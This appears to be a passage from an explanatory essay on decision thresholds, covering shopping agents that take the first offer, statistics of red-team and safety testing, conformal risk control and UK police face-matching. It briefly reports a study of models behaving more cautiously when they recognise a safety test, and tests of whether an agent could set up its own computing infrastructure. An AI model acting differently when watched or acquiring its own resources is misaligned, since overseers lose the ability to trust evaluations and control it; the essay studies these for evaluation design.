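A benchmark that adapts to the prompt can also let dangerous answers through. If nearly all of a model's answers to a request are dangerous, an answer at the 99th percentile may be dangerous and still pass. SITAlign's threshold of −12 is the same for every prompt, so it can in principle reject everything the model produces, but it may be far too strict for some prompts and too lax for others. For safety, a developer may need both a fixed minimum and a relative benchmark, and would have to check against independent judgements that the minimum means the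 same thing for different prompts.

### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Designers chose every threshold described so far, but language models in one simulated market acted like satisficers despite instructions to maximise. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had some models act as customers' assistants and others as businesses. The customers, businesses and prices were all invented. Each assistant searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. Its instructions were to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

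The assistants chose whichever proposal arrived first 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In some conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. Third proposals often had almost no chance of being chosen. Bansal and colleagues describe the agents as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer".

The study's summary reports that responding quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality, but not all the results fit that range. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. Where an assistant never chose a third proposal, the ratio has no finite value. The 10- to 30-fold figure also compares proposals by order of arrival and doesn't measure how much cheaper or better a late proposal must be to win, so it doesn't show that speed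 outweighs quality.

Studies from 2026 support the general pattern more than the specific 10- to 30-fold figure from the Microsoft study. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, repeats that figure and requires a model to pass a check for order effects before drawing conclusions about its preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) provides separate evidence. It measures how large a price premium a marketing cue can offset in a shopping agent's choices, and it found a strong bias towards options that come first. This bias is related, but it concerns the order of options rather than which business replies first.

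It is less clear that the assistants were satisficing in Simon's sense. A satisficer rejects offers below its threshold, while an agent that takes whatever comes first has no threshold. In one of the Microsoft experiments, giving assistants 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their proposals when these arrived early. If so, some assistants accepted offers that a satisficer with the customer's requirements as its threshold would have refused.

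Taking the first offer did little damage when all the likely offers were good. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when given only the three businesses that best matched each request. But even when every offer is acceptable, taking the first means paying more on average than comparing several. If three offers are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20, the first costs $15 on average and the cheapest costs $12.50. Unlike Simon's house seller, a software agent usually loses almost nothing by waiting for more offers, so under optimal stopping it would hold out for a price near the bottom of the range.

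The habit also affects businesses that never deal with a particular assistant. If most assistants buy from the first business to reply, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices, which also makes the market worse for customers who choose for themselves. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept the first proposal, but a market operator can act now. When several identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among them. An operator could therefore hold all proposals for a short time and deliver them together. It should also shuffle their order, given the bias that *A Cue's Hidden Price* found.

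## What statistical tests of a threshold can and cannot show

The experiments so far measured how a threshold changes an agent's behaviour. A buyer or regulator instead needs to know whether a finished system stays within a stated limit. The office manager in the first example will install the door camera only if it admits at most one stranger in 1,000. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so the supplier has to send strangers to the door and count how many get in.

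### How much a clean record proves

Suppose n strangers try the door and the camera keeps them all out. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A camera with a high error rate would be unlikely to produce one, so the supplier can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

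(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the supplier can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the camera admits fewer than one stranger in 1,000. After 300, the claim is only fewer than one in 100. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the supplier would then need some 4,700 trials to support the stricter claim.

The true error rate may be far below the bound or close to it, so a clean record doesn't rule out the 18 intruders a year in the first example.

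*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to evaluations in which testers try to get harmful answers from a language model. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful requests. A run with no harmful answers shows that the harm rate on similar requests is below 0.57 per cent. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 requests has a 59 per cent chance of answering all 520 without a failure.

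Kaur also calculated how far a clean run should change a regulator's mind. Suppose the regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After a clean run on 520 requests, the regulator should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7 per cent, so the benchmark is good evidence about common harms. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same run only lowers the chance of the higher one from 50 to about 44 per cent, which makes it very weak evidence about rare harms.

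Testing alone is impractical when failures are extremely rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a developer needs about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If the developer can prove mathematically that the program works on all but a millionth of its inputs, about 3,000 clean runs on the remainder are enough. This approach suits conventional programs better than neural networks, whose behaviour is much harder to prove anything about.

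Better testers can also reduce the number of tests needed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts would get a harmful answer from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign by this team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean requests at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the team would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would be only weak evidence of safety. A developer who relies on such a team has to measure how often it succeeds against both kinds of model, and Kaur reports that hardly any laboratory publishes even its success rate against a model with the dangerous ability.

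All these figures hold only if the trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many requests by rewording a few, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 3,000 requests in families of 25, and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard correction reduces the effective number to about 880. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 0.34 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

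### When real use differs from the test

A clean record is also evidence only about cases like those tested. Suppose all 3,000 strangers tried the door in daylight, and the camera admits one stranger in five at night. If a tenth of real strangers come at night, the camera admits at least 2 per cent of strangers overall, which is 20 times the manager's limit. Another 30,000 trials in daylight wouldn't reveal the problem.

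Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark requests had a textual similarity score of 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real ones, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. A model may also notice the difference, and *Evaluation Faking* (2025) describes how a model that recognises signs of a safety test can behave more cautiously than in normal use.

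Sometimes the test and the real task differ in structure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, considered how to test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Suppose testers start the agent ten times at the beginning of each of four stages, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the start, these results support a claim that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent would keep its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

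Medical researchers face a similar difficulty with side effects that no trial participant reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine trial results, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

### Trying again until the system passes

A camera that admits exactly one stranger in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. Suppose the supplier repeats the whole test with new strangers each time. The chance of at least one clean run in ten is

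1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A manager who sees only the successful run can't tell it from a pass at the first attempt. Seeing all ten runs makes the difference clear, because they will contain about 30 errors in total.

The weaker the test, the fewer attempts a bad system is likely to need to pass by luck. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a checker that wrongly accepts a bad program a quarter of the time. In three independent attempts, the program has a 37 in 64 chance (58 per cent) of passing at least once. The paper recommends fixing the total risk of a false pass and dividing it among the attempts. If the manager will allow ten attempts and wants a total risk of at most 5 per cent, each attempt can have a risk of 0.5 per cent. Each clean run must then include about 5,300 strangers instead of 3,000.

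Retesting is reasonable when the supplier has improved the camera since the last test. But a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on the same test is also selecting for lucky scores, which is the optimizer's curse again. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) analyses an automated process that replaces its current version whenever a new one scores higher. The recorded score rises even if none of the changes makes a real difference.

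*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measured this effect in software that surrounds and directs a language model. Three of the selected versions originally scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on fresh runs. With a pass mark of 0.31, all three would have passed on the original scores and failed on the fresh ones. A final test on tasks not used for selection removes this bias, provided the developer doesn't then use the result to choose another version.

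### Setting a threshold to limit average loss

Developers can also use test data to set a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps a system's expected loss below a chosen level without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

One of their examples is a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut. A model estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a polyp, and the program marks every pixel above a cut-off. A lower cut-off is more cautious, because the program marks more pixels and misses less of the polyp. The loss for an image is the share of the polyp's pixels that the program misses. Suppose doctors want the average loss to be no more than 10 per cent.

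The developer starts with n images in which experts have already outlined the polyps. These are the calibration data. For every possible cut-off, the developer works out the average loss on these images, then adds one imaginary image in which the program misses the entire polyp. The developer chooses the least cautious cut-off at which the average over all n + 1 images is still within the limit. In general, this means choosing the least cautious setting λ that satisfies

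n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration data, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. The imaginary image stands in for the next patient, whose loss nobody knows yet but cannot exceed B.

This allowance matters most when data are scarce. The program can miss an average of 9.91 per cent on a calibration set of 1,000 images, but only 5.5 per cent on a set of 20, and nothing on a set of nine. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated the program on 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others, repeating this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87 per cent, just under the target.

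The proof requires the calibration images and the next image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images from a new hospital with different equipment could break this condition. The loss must also never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of missed pixels meets this second condition, but a count of all errors may not, because a very cautious program marks a lot of healthy tissue. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without the second condition, the expected loss can be close to its maximum whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these cases, if the method for choosing the setting is stable enough.

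Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average, so it allows an occasional severe failure, as LARA's limit on average harm does. The average is also taken over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, and the set actually collected may produce a rule that misses the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) discusses this problem for conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalises. Conformal prediction gives a range or list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called its coverage. With 20 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, about 7 per cent of calibration sets produce a rule whose true coverage is below 80 per cent.

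### Groups hidden in the average

A system can meet an average target while failing one group badly. If it makes errors for 3 per cent of people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 23 per cent of everyone else, the average is exactly 5 per cent:

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%

A smaller group can have a higher error rate for the same average. If the average is 5 per cent, a group that makes up a tenth of the population could have an error rate of 50 per cent, and one that makes up a twentieth could have a rate of 100 per cent.

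This happens with real data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) studied software that predicts the properties of possible drugs, using data in which one class of molecule was three times as common as the other. For each percentage point of coverage the common class gained, the rare class lost three, and in some cases it lost almost all its coverage.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but this takes a lot of data. For a 95 per cent target, the standard method needs at least 19 calibration cases in every group, and for 99 per cent it needs 99. Dividing people by two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups makes 40 groups, so the 99 per cent target needs at least 3,960 cases, with 99 in each group. Testing each group also takes a lot of data. If 300 of the 3,000 strangers at the office door belong to one ethnic group and the camera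 admits none of them, the test shows only that it admits fewer than 1 per cent of that group.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of brain and memory measurements for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The forecasts gave ranges meant to contain a patient's later measurements 95 per cent of the time. In one set of patients, the ranges contained the later measurements of some high-risk groups at the following rates.

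| Patients | One threshold for everyone | Separate threshold per group | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a high-risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Low score on a memory and thinking test | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| More severe dementia | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

The single threshold worked poorly for patients with more severe dementia because their measurements were harder to predict, and more data would not have fixed that. Separate thresholds did worse for all three groups because each had too few calibration cases. With five cases, for instance, a threshold set at the largest error seen covers the next patient only five times in six. Zhong and colleagues' combined method reuses the data more efficiently and never sets a group's threshold below the general one. It came close to the target for all three groups, but its ranges were at least a third wider than the single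 threshold's, so doctors would learn less from them.

Zhong and colleagues found that coverage for high-risk groups fell below the target in 57 of 68 combinations, across two sets of patients, two forecasting models and two coverage targets. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 shortfalls to the single threshold, but the detailed results suggest that some came from separate thresholds.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) shows that measurements can exaggerate such failures. With separate thresholds and a 90 per cent target, the worst-off group in its tests had average coverage of between 85.6 and 88.4 per cent. Part of this shortfall came from small groups, some with only 13 calibration cases, and part came from picking the lowest of several noisy measurements, which makes the worst group look worse than it is. No method can remove every hidden difference,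 because mathematicians have proved that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

### What people do with the results

Equal coverage may still not help every group equally. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people for three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph, identifying it from a written biography, or recognising the emotion in a recorded voice. A quarter of the participants worked alone. The others also saw a model's list of likely answers, which included the right one about 90 per cent of the time, but they could choose an answer that wasn't on it.

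For some participants, the researchers made the lists with a single threshold. For others, they used separate thresholds that equalised coverage across the age groups or genders of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings. They then calculated how much the lists improved the odds of a correct answer for each group, and divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the lists helped equally with every group.

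| Task | Ratio with a single threshold | Ratio with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, women and men | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, women and men | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds increased the disparity in all three tasks, although some results for individual groups were not statistically significant. To reach 90 per cent coverage for a group on which the model performs worse, the method has to make the lists longer, and a long list is less useful to the person reading it. In the photograph task, the largest gap in average list length between age groups rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

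In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed this up using language models in place of human participants, which let them test more methods at low cost. Separate thresholds again produced larger disparities than a single one in the same three tasks, but the sizes were very different. In the voice task, the difference between the most-helped and least-helped groups rose from 1 to 28 per cent with people, and from 11 to 79 per cent with language models. The models are useful for ranking methods but not for predicting how large a disparity will be.

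Both studies recommend making the lists equally long for each group instead of equalising coverage. However, the lists for a difficult group will then leave out the right answer more often. That may be acceptable when a person can consider answers outside the list, as the participants could, but it is more dangerous when a program acts on the list automatically.

### Confidence targets for single answers

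A language model can apply a threshold to each answer by saying "I don't know" when its confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

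They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, which would make the break-even point 67 per cent.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 70 per cent chance has an expected score of −0.2.

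Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 60 of them correctly and a 30 per cent chance on each of the other 40.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Right-or-wrong score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 66 | 34 | 66 | −36 |
| Answers only the 60 easier questions | 54 | 6 | 54 | 36 |

The model can earn the 36 points only if it can tell which questions it is likely to get right. To do this, it needs to be well calibrated, at least around the target, so that answers it is 80 per cent confident in are right about 80 per cent of the time. If it is 80 per cent confident in answers that are right only 30 per cent of the time, it will answer everything and lose 36 points while trying to follow the rule.

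Common training methods can make this worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that rewarding a model only for right answers can damage its calibration. They also had models state their confidence, and reduced the reward by the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This improved both accuracy and calibration.

Apart from any problem with calibration, a model can largely ignore the target it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with stated targets. At t = 0.75, all 12 did worse than a model that never answers. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, and the abstention rate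 fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding mainly to the suggestion that they could abstain.

Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they did not have to judge this themselves, but they still barely responded to the target. Larger models have done somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the target rose, although at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still did worse than if they had never answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B also responded to the target but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the target.

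A developer can instead enforce the target with a separate program, which withholds any answer whose estimated chance of being right is too low. Moon found that this worked well at t = 0.5 when the program was calibrated on the same kind of questions it was tested on. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than telling the models they could abstain. Like conformal risk control, the method depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration.

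Even a model that follows the rule perfectly treats all errors alike. With t = 0.75, it will give both a dose of medicine and a film star's birthday if it is 80 per cent sure of each. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that penalties based on real harm would be impractical because they would depend on the question, the use and the user. A hospital could still set its own target. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even target is 0.99.

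### What a passed test entitles someone to say

The number of clean tests needed depends on how bad it would be to make the wrong decision. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers a given harm rate and half that rate equally likely. This regulator needs 915 clean tests to justify release if the higher rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent.

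Developers rarely publish enough for anyone else to make this calculation. In nine public safety documents for leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. Even those two numbers may not be enough. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave four harmful cases in 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to harmful responses, but not how often users would receive one.

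Suppose the door camera's supplier planned a single test in advance, sent 3,000 strangers to the door independently and recorded no errors. The manager can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the camera admits fewer than one in 1,000 strangers of the kind who took part, under the conditions of the test. If the supplier needed several attempts, the manager should say how many. The manager needs trials at night to make a claim about strangers at night, and about 3,000 error-free trials with members of a particular ethnic group to make the same claim about that group.

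## A police face-matching threshold in use

British police use a threshold much like the door camera's to search about 19 million custody images, the photographs officers take of people detained at police stations. POST, Parliament's science research office, puts the number at just over 16.5 million. The images are held in the Police National Database. An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can have a program compare it with the custody images and list the faces that score above the threshold. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of tests of the program published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

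The database opened in 2011, after an inquiry into the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence. Face searching was added in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

### How the threshold trades one error for another

The best evidence on the program's errors is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the collection also contained another photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these.

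That near-perfect record covers only people in the file. When someone isn't in the file, the highest-scoring face always belongs to somebody else, as it did for strangers under the door camera's maximising rule. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's photograph left out of the file, and counted a false positive whenever any face scored above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person returned, per 1,000 searches for someone in the file | False positives, per 1,000 searches for someone not in the file |
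|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people per 1,000 searches for someone in the file, and adds only 2 false positives per 1,000 searches for someone who isn't. Each further step finds fewer additional people and adds more false positives. The step from 0.80 to 0.75 finds 5 more people and adds 104 false positives.

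Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is and how often the person is in the file. Let π be the share of searches in which they are, M the harm of a missed match and F the harm of a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces total harm if

π × (rise in true matches) × M > (1 − π) × (rise in false positives) × F

If half of all searches are for people in the file, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 is worthwhile only when a missed match is at least 21 times as bad as a false positive. If a fifth are, a missed match must be at least 83 times as bad. The harm from a missed match may be very large, because it can leave a violent offender free. The harm from a false positive depends on what officers do with it.

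The laboratory's rates can't be applied directly to police work. Its photographs were mostly sharp, while CCTV stills are often poor, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that image quality affects the scores enough that police may need a different threshold. The file police search is also about 100 times larger than the test file, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, a file only ten times larger would raise the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 from 2.7 to about 24 per cent. The risk is actually concentrated on certain faces, so this estimate is only rough.

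### Error rates by group

The average false positive rate also hid large differences between groups, as averages can. The National Physical Laboratory found these rates when the person was not in the file:

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
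| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, young people also fared worse, with a rate of 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

Press reports said the program produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 setting, and it is imprecise because the rate for white women was so close to zero. At 0.70 the ratio is only about 5, but the gap between the two groups is 57 percentage points, compared with about 10 at 0.80. Someone who judged fairness by the ratio alone would prefer 0.70, even though it produces many more false matches for everyone.

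Each lowering of the threshold also brings a worse trade-off for some groups. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 nearly quadrupled the false positive rate for Black women, but the program found hardly any more of those who were in the file because it was already finding 99.4 per cent of them.

At 0.90, the laboratory recorded no false positives for any group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the volunteers included only 60 Black women, each photographed several times, and photographs of one person are not independent trials. If each woman counts as a single trial, then by the rule of three, the true false positive rate for Black women could be up to about 5 per cent. The program also missed matches unequally at this high threshold, finding 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers. Missed matches mostly harm victims of crime,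 whereas a false positive harms someone whose photograph is in the custody file.

That person usually belongs to the same group as the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear at the top of the list if the suspects had the same demographic mix as people arrested by police and the threshold were 0.70. Black women made up about 1 per cent of those arrests but 9 per cent of the top-ranked wrong faces. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong faces. The test's reference file held equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so the exact shares would differ in use.

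### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, describes what followed, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

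The council's documents acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. They also recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't measure how much effectiveness the police lost, because false positives count as possible matches just as true matches do. On the laboratory's clear photographs, even a rise from 0.70 to 0.90 would lose only about 8 true matches per 100 searches for people in the file. At those rates, lost true matches could explain at most 8 points of the 42-point fall, and the rest would be false positives that officers no longer had to rule out. Real CCTV images would probably lose more true matches, because poor pictures of the right person score lower. The council could have sampled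 the searches that stopped returning matches and checked how many of the earlier results had been correct. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe report only the fall in the number of matches.

Evidence from Scotland suggests that few searches identify anyone. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches of two databases, one of them the Police National Database, and found evidence that 81 of them, about 2 per cent, produced a positive match or lead. The true figure may be higher because the review could count only outcomes that left evidence, but 2 per cent is still far below 56 per cent.

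The forces still had a serious argument for the lower threshold, because a solved murder can outweigh many wasted checks and face searches also help to identify missing and dead people. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, describes crimes that officers solved with the technology. These cases show that searching is useful, but they would support the lower threshold only if the higher one would have missed the offender.

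Police responded to the loss of leads by lowering the threshold, as a chooser may in Simon's account of satisficing, while the Home Office took the slower course of buying a better algorithm. A newer algorithm might have eased the conflict much earlier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec cut its false match rate for its worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, from 1.9 per cent in a 2018 update to 0.5 per cent in a version it submitted for testing in 2024.

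The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before, so it could not question the council's autumn 2024 decision at the time. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this late notice disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

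Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in force. The Home Office's *Summary* says that the setting police use returns over 99 per cent of true matches. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds reach that figure in the laboratory's results. At 0.80, nearly one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the file returned somebody else. The *Summary* says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

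### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions, not the program. A trained operator compares each returned face with the suspect's picture, and an investigating officer then reviews any confirmed match. Under police rules, the result is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and officers need other evidence before acting on it. If these checks work, a false positive wastes a few minutes of an operator's time, F in the formula is small, and a low threshold is easy to justify.

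The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its report is not evidence for or against this defence. Suppose forces run 10,000 searches a month for people who aren't in the file, and officers wrongly confirm one false positive in 50. At the laboratory's rates, they would pursue about 65 wrong people a month with a threshold of 0.70, about 5 with 0.80 and fewer than one with 0.85. Officers' review removes 98 per cent of the false positives at every threshold, but more than a hundred times as many remain at 0.70 as at 0.85. Officers may also wrongly confirm more than one in 50, because they see the faces that most resemble the suspect.

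In December 2025 the Home Office said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to look at how forces used the searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026 on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the searching of images after an event. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Others made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately.

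The inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defence without overturning it. The inspectors described serious over-reliance in only a small number of cases, and most officers may well follow the rules. But the defence was that people review every result properly, and the case for the lower threshold depends heavily on that review. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match. If that figure is comparable with the council's, officers now have more results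 to check than before the threshold went up in 2024.

### The harm that nobody counted

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of people could have been misidentified, since police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. That is possible, but nobody has measured the share of false positives that officers went on to confirm, which any estimate needs.

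Counting arrests would miss much of the harm anyway. In London, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, a separate system that scans passers-by, wrongly picked out Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. Officers did not arrest Thompson, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. People questioned after a database search may never learn that a face match led detectives to them, because police do not always log their searches. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch made this point about the inspectors' report, Bot Mutiny notes. In its own audits, the ICO also called for clearer records and found that forces complied less well with the rules on retrospective searches than with those on live cameras, Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports.

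The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, knew of no individual case of harm but attributed this more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025). Because the records are so poor, the absence of known cases is weak evidence either way.

The people affected by the two errors did not have equal access to the decision-makers. Forces noticed the missing leads within weeks and could raise the problem directly with the council that set the threshold. People in the custody file had neither the information nor a way to complain, and the regulator who might have spoken for them did not know. This one episode shows how a threshold can move towards the interests of those who can see its harmful effects, but it can't establish that police elsewhere would make the same choice, or that the lower threshold did more harm than good.

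### A new algorithm and a new law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service. A companion *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operation early in 2026 and expected to start using it that year. The inspectors' report of November 2026 still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the change had not removed the problem from the searches they examined.

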